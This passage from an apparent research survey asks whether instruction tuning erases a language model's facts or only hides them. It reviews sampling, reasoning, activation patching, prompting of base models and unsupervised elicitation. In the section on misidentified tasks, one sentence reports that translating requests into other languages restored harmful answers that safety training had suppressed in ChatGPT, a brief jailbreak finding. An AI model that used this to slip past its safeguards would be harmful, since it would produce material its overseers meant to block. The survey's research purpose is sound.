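| More samples | Draws hundreds of answers instead of ten | Some of the answers will be lucky guesses |
| Reasoning first | Lets the model write before it answers | The model may infer the answer from other facts |
| Brief retraining | Trains the model on a few old facts, then tests it on others | If the tested facts are in the training data, the model simply learns them again |

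Recovering a fact from the tuned model even once is good evidence that it survived, as long as the method didn't supply it. Failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that it was erased. Suppose a base model gives the city where a minor composer died a probability of 0.3, and the tuned version gives it 0.01. Ten samples from the tuned model will include the right city only about 10% of the time, so a small test would usually count the fact as lost. With 300 samples, the chance rises to 95%. A model with no information about the composer, choosing evenly among 5,000 cities, would give the right one a probability of 0.0002, 50 times less than the tuned model does. The tuned model therefore probably still holds some information about the composer, though this could be only his nationality, which would also narrow the choice.

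### Guessing the wrong task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argued that fine-tuning often leaves an ability in place but changes the model's guess about which task it faces. A prompt can fit several tasks, so the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over them:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task)

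Suppose a model given the prompt "The area of Vygozero is" produces the right figure with probability 0.8 if it treats the text as an encyclopedia entry and 0.1 if it treats it as part of a chat. A base model that gives the encyclopedia reading a weight of 0.9 produces the right figure 73% of the time. If tuning cuts that weight to 0.2, the rate falls to 24%, although the model's knowledge of the lake hasn't changed.

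Kotha and colleagues first tested the idea on small networks trained on two kinds of artificial regression problem. After fine-tuning on one kind, the networks did worse on the other, as if they were solving the kind used in fine-tuning. Some of the lost performance returned when the researchers made the problems look less like the fine-tuning data but still require the same ability. With real language models, they translated the requests into other languages, because most fine-tuning data is in English. This restored some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and some of the reasoning ability lost in training on code. It also brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed in ChatGPT.

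These are general abilities, and a single change of wording can restore one across thousands of prompts, but this may not hold for facts. Khalil and Mourad similarly tried to make a request look unlike chat data by using a completion prompt, and it did not help the tuned Gemma 3 models. So misidentifying the task doesn't explain the Gemma 3 losses in any simple way, unless tuning made the models treat all text as chat.

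### Reasoning before answering

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues ran their test for known facts twice, with thinking switched off and on. Together with their passage test for encoded facts, this sorts the facts into these groups:

| | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
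| Not encoded | Under 0.5% of cases, left out | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |

In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that the model could not state directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts it had not encoded. It seems more likely that thinking helps a model find a fact it already holds than that it mainly helps the model guess, since guessing should produce closer figures. Guessing could still produce some gap, because a model that lacks one fact often lacks the related facts it would need to infer it, but these questions need no chain of inference.

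The hard-to-reach facts were mostly obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Thinking added 11 percentage points for the popular facts and 20 for the obscure ones.

The study compares none of its 13 models (versions of Gemini, GPT and Gemma 3) with their base versions, so it doesn't settle what instruction tuning does. A fact that a chat model encodes but can't state may have been just as hard to reach before tuning. The Gemma 3 results are still suggestive, since Khalil and Mourad found the largest losses in this family. The 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode only 23% of the facts, and without thinking, Gemma 3 models had encoded but couldn't recall up to 40% of them. These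 models therefore hold many facts that they don't state, and some of the facts that seem to have been lost in tuning could be among them.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking with extra sampling. It used models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions, and drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions. At every number of samples, the models found the right answer to more questions with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B on one question set, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions it got right. A model can therefore produce some facts with reasoning that it doesn't produce in 100 direct attempts, so the 8 to 12 samples used to measure the drop in Gemma 3's ceilings can't show that a fact is gone.

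Their most useful experiment on erasure replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The filler contains no information about the questions, so the extra correct answers must have come from the weights. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, which suggests the model used the additional tokens for computation. Padding stopped helping beyond a certain length, about 2,000 tokens on one set.

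Real reasoning helped more than filler, and Gekhman and colleagues traced most of the difference to related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. They extracted these facts, deleted any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. The result is weaker evidence about what the model has stored than the filler result, because related facts can also help the model guess. False facts in the reasoning also made a wrong final answer more likely.

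A model may also need training to reason its way to a fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions and found that, by default, they did not reason in the way that best helps recall, but that reinforcement learning could teach them to do it better. So a tuned model that reasons and still doesn't find a fact may have reasoned badly rather than lost the fact.

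### Activation patching

The methods so far work from outside the network, but Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked inside it in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the finished chat versions and with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. Each prompt showed four solved examples and then a statement for the model to label "TRUE" or "FALSE".

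To find where a fact enters the computation, they used activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. The model reads a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and answers "FALSE".
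3. The model reads the false statement again, but the researchers overwrite one hidden state, for one token at one layer, with the saved one from the true statement.
4. They record how far the answer moves towards "TRUE", measured as log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]. A large move means that this position carries information that decides the answer.

They repeated the third and fourth steps for every token and layer and averaged over the 11 to 487 pairs of statements in each set. The resulting map showed that the positions that mattered were the subject, the object and the last token. For the finished chat versions, the correlation between the base model's map and the tuned model's map was between 0.980 and 0.999 on all seven sets. The correlations were similar for the supervised fine-tuned versions, except for Mistral on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. That model was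 so biased towards "TRUE", even for false statements, that almost any patch appeared to work.

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning barely changes where a model stores knowledge. The correlations between the two models' maps make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers rescaled each map to its own range and set everything in the lower half of that range to zero. Most positions probably match because both maps have a zero there. The rescaling also removes any overall difference in strength, so a tuned model in which every effect was half as large would produce the same map. Since each map averages over a whole set of facts, a tuned model could also lose one fact in ten without changing the pattern.

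Du and colleagues also patched hidden states between models. When they patched states from the base model into the tuned one, the answer almost always changed as it should. Patching in the other direction often didn't have this effect. They infer that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones, which the base model can't use. The later layers of the tuned model can evidently still turn the right internal state into the right answer. But the patch supplies that state from the base model, so it doesn't show that the tuned model would have produced it by itself. A model that had lost the fact would fail to produce it.

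The internal signal for truth also remained after tuning. Du and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction that points from false to true. In six tests, the direction from base Llama sorted the chat model's hidden states into true and false about as well as the chat model's own direction, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to the chat model's hidden states flipped its answers as effectively as adding the chat model's own direction. The method can detect changes, as it did with the direction for refusing requests. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

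### Simple statements and rare facts

Du and colleagues tested statements that the models had ample opportunity to learn well. Their largest sets place cities in countries and compare numbers ("Seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three"). To align the tokens, they kept only statements that fit the most common pattern, such as those with a one-token country name, which left between a third and a half of the original data. In the instruction-tax results, the gap was smallest for similar facts, those about borders between countries. Du and colleagues may therefore have tested facts with hardly any loss to explain. Labelling statements true or false also tests recognition rather than open recall.

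The truth signal itself may be weaker for less familiar material. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the surface of statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They trained new classifiers on each altered set to separate true from false statements using the model's hidden states, so a low score can't be explained by a classifier having seen only normal wording. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the classifiers scored at least 0.96 on simple statements, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scores fell as the text became less like the pretraining data, which Haller and colleagues estimated from the probability the model assigned to it. The fall was steepest on MMLU exam questions, and it occurred even on questions the model had answered correctly.

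They varied the wording, not the rarity of the facts, so this evidence is only indirect. But a fact that appears in a handful of documents has probably reached the model in only a few wordings. I would expect the clear pattern found for cities and countries to be less reliable for such facts, which are the ones tuned models seem to stop stating.

### Undoing part of the change

Another way to test for erasure is to remove part of the change that training made to the weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter language model OLMo 2 on documents that state new facts about invented people or real products. During training, they tracked 422 older facts, 87% of which the model had recalled before fine-tuning.

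They then split the total change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning into a sum of simple patterns and subtracted only the largest one. On average, that pattern made up about 15% of the change, measured by squared size.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the subtraction | New facts recalled | New facts after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
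| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random pattern of the same size did not change recall of the old facts. The actual subtraction also removed some of the new facts, so Palit and colleagues checked, for the real products, whether it merely moved the model back to an earlier point in training. When the edited model recalled 34% of the new facts, it recalled 88% of the old ones, whereas the ordinary model recalled only 73% of the old facts when it had learned 34% of the new ones.

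Their explanation is that the new facts all had answers that the old facts never used. Training therefore pushed the model towards the new answers whatever the question, which hid the old facts without scrambling them. In a small network trained on fictional biographies, recall of the old facts fell to 12% at the worst point. But when the researchers ranked only the answers that the old facts used, the right one still came first for 86% of the facts. With the invented people, the model began to recall old facts again as it finished learning the new ones, although it never saw the old ones during fine-tuning.

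Each old fact also drifted separately, a slower change that did more lasting damage and that Palit and colleagues call erosion. After 400 training steps on the invented people, the model recalled 70% of the old facts with the common push removed, down from 87% at the start. This 17-point loss is a better candidate for real erasure than anything in the comparisons of base and tuned models. But the subtraction removes the common push only approximately, and the researchers didn't retrain the language model on a few old facts to see whether the others would return.

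This was training on new facts, but instruction tuning might also push the weights in a shared direction, because all the answers in its data are in the style of an assistant. The base and tuned weights of Gemma 3 are both public, so researchers could subtract the largest part of the change between them and repeat the area test. The weight averaging that Harmon and colleagues tried is less selective, because it shrinks every part of the change by the same proportion.

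Brief retraining can also show that an apparently lost ability was only suppressed. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a model trained on repeated solutions to reasoning problems, which lost much of its accuracy in later training. Nudging the model recovered 41% of its extra loss after instruction tuning, but only 6.5% after a stage of training on bare answers. By a criterion fixed in advance, this meant that the model had lost the competence itself. But after the instruction tuning, a single training update raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to a comparison model. The paper withdrew its first conclusion in favor of the view that training had suppressed the reasoning. Although five updates can revive a habit that applies to every problem, there is no reason to expect them to revive thousands of separate facts unless something shared is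 hiding them all.

### What would count as erasure

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model on purpose, suggests that erasing knowledge is hard and that proving it has been erased is even harder. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased one logical clause from a network, but the network could regain it after fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that a measure of how accessible knowledge remains inside a model predicts how much of it will return with retraining. But the prediction held for whole models, and the measure could not confirm that a model had lost any particular item.

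*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) retrained models on the material they had unlearned. The models recovered part of their lost performance, but less completely when the unlearning had removed more. This partial recovery is hard to interpret, because the retraining may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again.

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus got around this problem in the 1880s by measuring how much faster people relearn a list than they learned it the first time. Researchers could run the same comparison on a language model. They would match facts that the base model states and the tuned model doesn't with equally obscure facts that neither can state, then briefly train the tuned model on both sets. If it learns the lost facts no faster than the others, and prompting, sampling and reasoning have also failed to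 recover them, it is reasonable to conclude that tuning erased them. Retraining on half of the lost facts and testing the other half would show whether they had become harder to reach for a shared reason. In Palit and colleagues' simplest model, repeating 16 of 128 old facts during fine-tuning raised the lowest recall of the unrepeated facts from 17% to 50%, but did much less to prevent erosion.

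No published comparison of a base model with its tuned version seems to have tested thoroughly whether the missing knowledge is erased or only harder to reach. Khalil and Mourad tried a second prompt format and a modest number of samples, which shows that the tuned Gemma 3 rarely states the missing areas but not that it has lost them. I think lost access explains more of the gap than erasure does, because researchers have recovered missing knowledge in nearly every setting where they looked for it, though almost none of those settings was instruction tuning. Some weakly learned facts have probably eroded as well. Running Calderon and colleagues' passage test on both versions of Gemma 3 could cheaply identify facts that may have eroded, by finding those that the base model can complete and the tuned model can't. Even profiling a frontier model with their full set of questions cost only about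 $500.

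## Which prompts draw knowledge out of a base model?

A tester who prompts a base model badly will underestimate what it knows, and therefore how much of that knowledge was lost in tuning. Several research groups have tried to draw more knowledge out of base models, with methods ranging from half a sentence of prompting to hundreds of samples per question.

### Unfinished sentences and bare lists

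The simplest prompt is a sentence that stops just before the answer. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) tried this and some variants on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg (1939).

| Prompt | How the model continued |
|---|---|
| "Peter Grünberg was born in" | Munich in 1939 |
| The same, after two sentences giving other people's correct birth years | 1939 |
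| The same, after two sentences with false birth years | 1939 |
| "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg" | 2007 |
| Four names with correct birth years, then "Peter Grünberg" | 1939 |
| Four names, three of them with false birth years, then "Peter Grünberg" | 2007 |

The first prompt could be completed with a place or a year, and the model supplied both (Grünberg was actually born in Pilsen). Adding two solved sentences made it clear that the answer should be a year. False years worked as well as true ones because the words "was born in" already showed that the sentence was about birth. A bare list lacks those words, so the model has to infer from the pairs how each name relates to its number. Grünberg won a Nobel Prize in 2007 and everyone else on the list was also a laureate, so a model that hadn't inferred the relation could easily take the list to be about prizes.

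Bare lists need more examples, and the examples must be correct, but the lists draw out more facts. Across four open models, long lists produced the right answer for 61% of facts, compared with 45% for sentence prompts written by people and 32% for those found by automated search. Much of the advantage came from the form of the answer. When Wu and colleagues instead checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than 99 alternatives, lists scored 78% and human-written sentences 71%.

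A list also leaves less room for accidental hints. An earlier study found that "is elected" worked better than "has the position of" for questions about the offices people held. Wu and colleagues point out that "elected" is a hint to leave out professors. They prompted 49 open models with bare lists and extracted fewer facts from the instruction-tuned versions, though part of the difference may come from the missing chat template.

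When the questions have nothing in common, a tester can show the model solved questions instead. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives its base models an instruction to reply with only a name, two solved questions (who wrote *1984* and what the capital of France is), and then the real question with a blank for the answer. The tuned models get the same instruction inside their chat template but no solved questions, so the two groups aren't tested in quite the same way.

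### Turning a base model into an assistant

URIAL, which Lin and colleagues designed after their token-shift analysis, is a single prompt that goes before every request. It is 1,011 tokens long and opens with a system text, which introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and asks for answers that are helpful, well structured and free of anything fake or harmful. Three requests with complete answers follow:

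- how best to torture a friend who stole money, which the answer declines to explain, suggesting help with anger or a report to the authorities instead
- how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights
- what the common types of renewable energy are

The answers in the three examples are written in the style of ChatGPT. They open with a greeting, put the substance in a numbered list where one makes sense, and close with a reminder or an offer of more help. The user's request comes last, under the same headings as the examples, so the most likely continuation is another answer in the same style. Unless the request is about renewable energy or police interviews, the examples contain almost no information that would help answer it, so the facts in the reply must come from the model's weights.

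Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful requests for safety. The table shows the averages over all six qualities.

| Model | Base, request in a simple template | Base, URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
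| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Style accounts for much of the gain. Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written solved examples, and 3.72 with the most relevant examples from 800,000 stored answers. Even its factuality score rose from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL, although URIAL's examples supply no more facts about the request. The model may have stated more of what it knew, but GPT-4, which scored the answers, may also have mistaken good organisation for accuracy. People who compared 100 pairs of answers preferred URIAL to the tuned Mistral in 20% of cases, preferred the tuned Mistral in 9%, and saw no difference in 71%.

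### URIAL on stronger base models

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran URIAL on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave them access to. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 requests, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scored the replies out of 10. The table gives some of their results, with URIAL's score first and the tuned model's second.

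| Model | First reply | Reply to the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

Averaged over both replies, the tuned version scored higher in all nine pairs. On the first reply alone, URIAL scored higher only for Llama 2 70B and the older Mistral, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. Their result therefore seems to hold for a few models from 2023 whose tuning was fairly weak, but not for later ones. URIAL did worst on follow-ups, probably because all its examples end after one reply. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two replies each, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though the newer Mistral's barely changed.

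These scores don't measure lost or missing facts. MT-Bench also covers writing, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4's lead over its base version could come entirely from better explanations.

Sampling settings turned out to matter nearly as much as the examples. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable next token and penalized tokens already in the text, which stops a base model from repeating itself. With the same settings and no examples, the newer Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first replies, against 7.00 with URIAL. A tester who gets nonsense from a base model at a high temperature may need to change the settings before blaming the prompt.

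### Many more examples

When Lin and colleagues used eight examples instead of three, Llama 2 7B became safer but slightly worse in every other respect. Newer base models accept prompts long enough for hundreds of examples. Zhao and colleagues drew examples from a collection of 4,000 high-quality answers and used up to about 50 with Mistral 7B and more than 200 with Llama 3.1 8B. First-reply scores rose until the prompt had 10 to 30 examples, then levelled off below the tuned model's score. Llama's first-reply scores fell slightly after 100 examples. Follow-up scores kept falling as the number of examples grew and dropped below the base model's score with no prompt, apparently because the model copied the examples' single-reply pattern more closely.

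Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding them in bulk. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the highest-scoring one, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-reply score from 6.95 to 7.61. Adding a fifth and sixth raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. However, they chose the examples using the same benchmark they reported scores on. On a different test, the chosen fourth example helped Llama but hurt Mistral, which suggests that part of the gain came from fitting the benchmark.

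They also fine-tuned the base models on the same examples. On first replies, Mistral did about equally well with up to 50 examples, whether they were in the prompt or used for fine-tuning. Llama did as well with 20 to 30 examples in the prompt as it did after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 4,000. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups, even though the fine-tuning examples, like those in the prompt, had only one reply each.

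### Which parts of the prompt matter

Two groups tested the parts of URIAL separately in 2024. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) divided it into the format (the headings that separate requests from answers), the system text and the examples, and tested every combination on three sizes of Llama 2. GPT-4o scored the answers to 200 requests on a scale up to 5. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 4.83 with all three parts, 4.73 with only the examples, 3.81 with only the format and system text, and 2.12 with the bare request. The 7-billion-parameter model with only the examples scored 4.28, higher than the largest model without them. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the system text made no clear difference once they controlled for the examples.

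They also changed the examples to see what the model takes from them. The table gives first-reply scores out of 10.

| What the prompt shows | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three requests without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Three answers without requests | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Three requests, each with another one's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Three requests, each with an answer from an unrelated category | 4.13 | 3.73 |
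| Three requests with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The answers alone gave nearly the full benefit, which fits the idea that the examples mostly teach the style of a reply. But mismatched answers worked worse than no examples, presumably because they showed the model a document in which the answers have nothing to do with the requests. False birth years did no harm in the sentences about Grünberg, where the question was already clear.

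An assistant's style can also make a fact harder to draw out. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 2 the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and counted a response as correct if its first sentence contained the answer.

| Model and prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, question alone | 30.7% | 36.3% | 42.2% |
| Base, URIAL | 27.5% | 30.2% | 34.3% |
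| Chat, question alone | 18.6% | 21.8% | 29.4% |
| Chat, with its standard system text | 10.2% | 15.8% | 18.0% |

They read this as a sign that alignment can reduce what a model knows, whether through tuning or through a prompt. However, a prompt can't remove anything from the weights, and the scoring rule penalises politeness because it counts only the first sentence. URIAL teaches the base model to begin with something like "Hello! Absolutely", and a chat model may use its first sentence to thank the user. The system text alone cut the largest chat model's score from 29.4% to 18.0%, so the gap between the chat and base models is at best a rough guide to lost knowledge. The rule also ignored any repetition or digression after the base model's first sentence. The shorter prompt was better for a tester who only wants the fact.

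### Sampling and voting

Khalil and Mourad give up on the assistant altogether. Their recipe for the 2026 competition, where the difference between base and tuned weights was largest for Gemma 3, never puts a question to the base model except to check candidate award winners. It has five steps:

1. Write one sentence or line for each kind of fact, with a gap for the subject and another for the answer.
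2. Fill it in for 4 to 12 subjects from the labelled training data, then add the new subject and stop where its answer should begin. For facts that can have no answer, about a third of the examples end in "none".
3. Sample 64 to 256 continuations at a temperature of 0.7.
4. Group the answers that the competition's scoring software would treat as the same.
5. Return the answers that recur often enough, or nothing if none does.

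| Kind of fact | Line to complete | Examples | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The total area of X is Y square kilometres. | 5 | 64 |
| Venue capacity | The seating capacity of X is Y. | 5 | 64 |
| Bordering countries | Countries sharing a land border with X: Y | 12 | 128 |
| Stock exchanges | X stock exchange listings: Y | 12 | 256 |
| City of death | City where X died (or none if alive as of 1 July 2026): Y | 12 | 128 |
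| Award winners | Recipients of X: Y | 4 | 64 |

The "none" examples matter because a prompt in which every person has a city of death implies that the next person does too. Temperature made little difference between 0.3 and 1.3. At very low temperatures the samples were nearly identical, so voting added almost nothing. The same problem limited the tuned models in Munjal and colleagues' comparison.

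For areas and capacities, the software takes each sampled number c in turn and counts the samples within 5% of it. It then returns the median of the largest group:

C(c) = {v : |v − c| ≤ 0.05c}

Suppose ten samples for the area of a lake give 980, 1,000, 1,020, 1,040, 1,060, 1,500, 1,500, 1,500, 10,200 and "about the size of Luxembourg". The software discards the last sample, which contains no number, and counts the rest.

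| c | Range within 5% | Samples in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 980 | 931 to 1,029 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 950 to 1,050 | 4 |
| 1,020 | 969 to 1,071 | 5 |
| 1,040 | 988 to 1,092 | 4 |
| 1,060 | 1,007 to 1,113 | 3 |
| 1,500 | 1,425 to 1,575 | 3 |
| 10,200 | 9,690 to 10,710 | 1 |

The group around 1,020 is the largest, and its median is 1,020. A vote that counted only identical numbers would have returned 1,500. If the true area is 1,050, the answer of 1,020 counts as correct.

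For the other kinds of fact, the system returns every answer whose share of the samples reaches a threshold. For each kind, Khalil and Mourad chose the threshold that scored best on the training data. A city of death needed at least 40% of the samples. Suppose that 128 samples about a composer include Vienna 58 times, Graz 30 times and "none" 40 times. The system returns Vienna, which has 45%. If Vienna had appeared only 48 times, or 38%, the system would have returned nothing, even if every other city was much less common.

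An empty answer scores 1 if the person is alive, so a system should name a city only when the city is more likely to be right than the person is to be alive. About 40% of the people in these questions are alive, which is close to the fitted threshold. A system that always returned an empty answer would therefore score about 0.40 on this part of the competition. The full system scored 0.57, so much of its score comes from correctly giving no answer rather than from recalling cities.

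### Checking whether the person is dead

Voting can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model names the same city in most of its samples for someone who is still alive, that city will pass the threshold. Khalil and Mourad therefore added a separate prompt that asks only for the person's status. It shows ten lines of the form "As of 1 July 2026, X is alive", half of them with "dead" instead, and stops before the last word of the line for the new person. If all 16 samples are "alive", the system returns nothing. Whether a person is alive is more widely documented than where they died, so a base model should know it more often. But Gemma 3 came out in 2025, and no prompt can make it recall a death that happened after its training data ended.

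The check raised the score for cities of death by 0.030, or three people in a hundred. A similar yes-or-no check recovered award winners who appeared in only a few samples and added 0.027, but there were only ten award questions.

The scores also rose with the number of samples, though not in a way that isolates their effect.

| Samples per question | Official score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.622 |
| 24 | 0.629 |
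| 64, with a new line for stock exchanges | 0.660 |

Increasing the samples from 8 to 24 raised the score by less than 0.01. The last step added 0.031, but Khalil and Mourad changed the stock-exchange line in the same run. Stock-exchange questions make up 100 of the 475, so a gain of 0.10 on them would add 0.021 overall, two-thirds of the increase. The final system scored 0.684, up from 0.660. The checks on living people and award winners together explain only about 0.007 of that rise, since each affects only part of the test. Most of the rest probably came from using 128 or 256 samples for lists. Areas and capacities gained nothing beyond 64 samples.

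### The cost of the recipe

By these sample counts, the system generated about 60,000 completions to answer 475 questions, not counting the extra checks. That is a manageable amount of compute for a model of this size. Running the validation and test questions took 21 minutes on two Nvidia H100 processors. Preparation takes more work, because the recipe needs labelled examples to build every prompt and fit every threshold, and the thresholds need refitting whenever the number of samples or examples changes. Khalil and Mourad also wrote the two extra checks by hand, each for a single kind of fact.

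Getting a high score from a tuned model also takes preparation. In the same competition, Bui and colleagues scored 0.43 on the validation questions by asking a tuned Mistral model directly, and 0.65 after writing a separate reasoning procedure for each kind of fact. Removing the step that lets the model decide there is no answer lowered the score to 0.57. On the official test they scored 0.62, not far below the base model, and they usually needed one main answer per question rather than a hundred.

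Someone who wants to know why a composer left Vienna has no fill-in-the-blank line, dozen solved examples or threshold, and would expect a sentence in reply rather than a name. The base model could not explain its answer or take a follow-up question without another prompt written for that purpose. Even for the facts it was designed to retrieve, the method depends on the questions resembling the training data. Given a list of medieval composers, all of them dead, the 40% threshold would make the system return nothing in many cases where its best guess could only have helped the score.

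## Can a base model sort true claims from false ones without being given answers?

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict what people write, including the many things that aren't true. Napoleon was about as tall as most Frenchmen of his day, but many jokes and articles call him short, so "short" is a good prediction for the word after "Napoleon was unusually". The training text probably included corrections too, so the weights may encode both the truth and the mistake. Sampling and voting can't reliably separate the two, because they return whatever answers the model makes likely.

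In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the benchmark TruthfulQA from questions that invite models to repeat errors from their training text. They found that the largest models of the time were generally the least truthful, presumably because a larger model learns its training text better, errors included. That finding is limited to models from 2021, but Chen and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in a small TruthfulQA test, where the larger base Llama 2 scored below the smaller one.

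The usual way to teach a model to tell true claims from false ones is to train it on claims that people have labeled as true or false. This fails when those people share a misconception or when the claims are too hard for them to judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method in which a base model labels the claims itself, without being given any correct answers.

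### Scoring a set of labels

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of true and false labels that fits together best according to the model. Each claim ends with "I think this Claim is", and the label is the next word. The score for a labelled set is:

U = α × Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can infer each claim's label from the labels of the other claims. To compute it, the software leaves out one claim's label, puts all the other labelled claims before that claim as a few-shot prompt, and reads the probability that the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The sum is high when the labels follow a rule the model recognises. The constant α sets the weight of this term and usually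 starts at 50.

The other term counts contradictions between labels, using simple rules. Two solutions to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Without this penalty, the search could score well by giving every claim the same label, because a language model readily continues a repeated pattern.

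Take four claims:

1. Napoleon was of about average height for his time.
2. Napoleon was unusually short.
3. Goldfish can remember things for months.
4. Goldfish forget everything within seconds.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do 3 and 4. The table uses invented probabilities, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of logs | Contradictions | U |
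|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False (the facts) | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, False, True (the myths) | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, False, False, True (a mixture) | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −25.1 |

Among the labellings without contradictions, the one that marks the facts as true scores highest. But the score doesn't measure truth. If the model found the myths easier to predict from one another, so that 0.8 and 0.6 were swapped, ICM would label the myths as true.

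The last row has the best score because its four contradictions subtract only 4 points, while α multiplies the other term by 50. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximising the score left many contradictions, so they made the search repair them directly.

### The search

A thousand claims have 2^1000 possible labellings, far too many to check. ICM instead adds labels one at a time, using a version of simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on so that it doesn't get stuck:

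1. Choose eight claims and label them at random.
2. Draw another claim, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to claims already labelled. The draw can also return a labelled claim, which allows the search to correct an earlier mistake.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable, given the current labelled set.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
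5. Keep the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Every label adds a negative number to the sum, so a new label raises U only if it makes the others more predictable. If the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the label doesn't change the probabilities of the others, U falls by 5.3. The search would keep that label 59% of the time at the first step, but only 3% of the time by step 300, when T is about 1.5.

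The eight random labels show the model what the task looks like. The model performed near chance when it started with no labels, and the search often got stuck when every claim started with a random label. Accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues made all eight starting labels wrong, because later steps could correct them.

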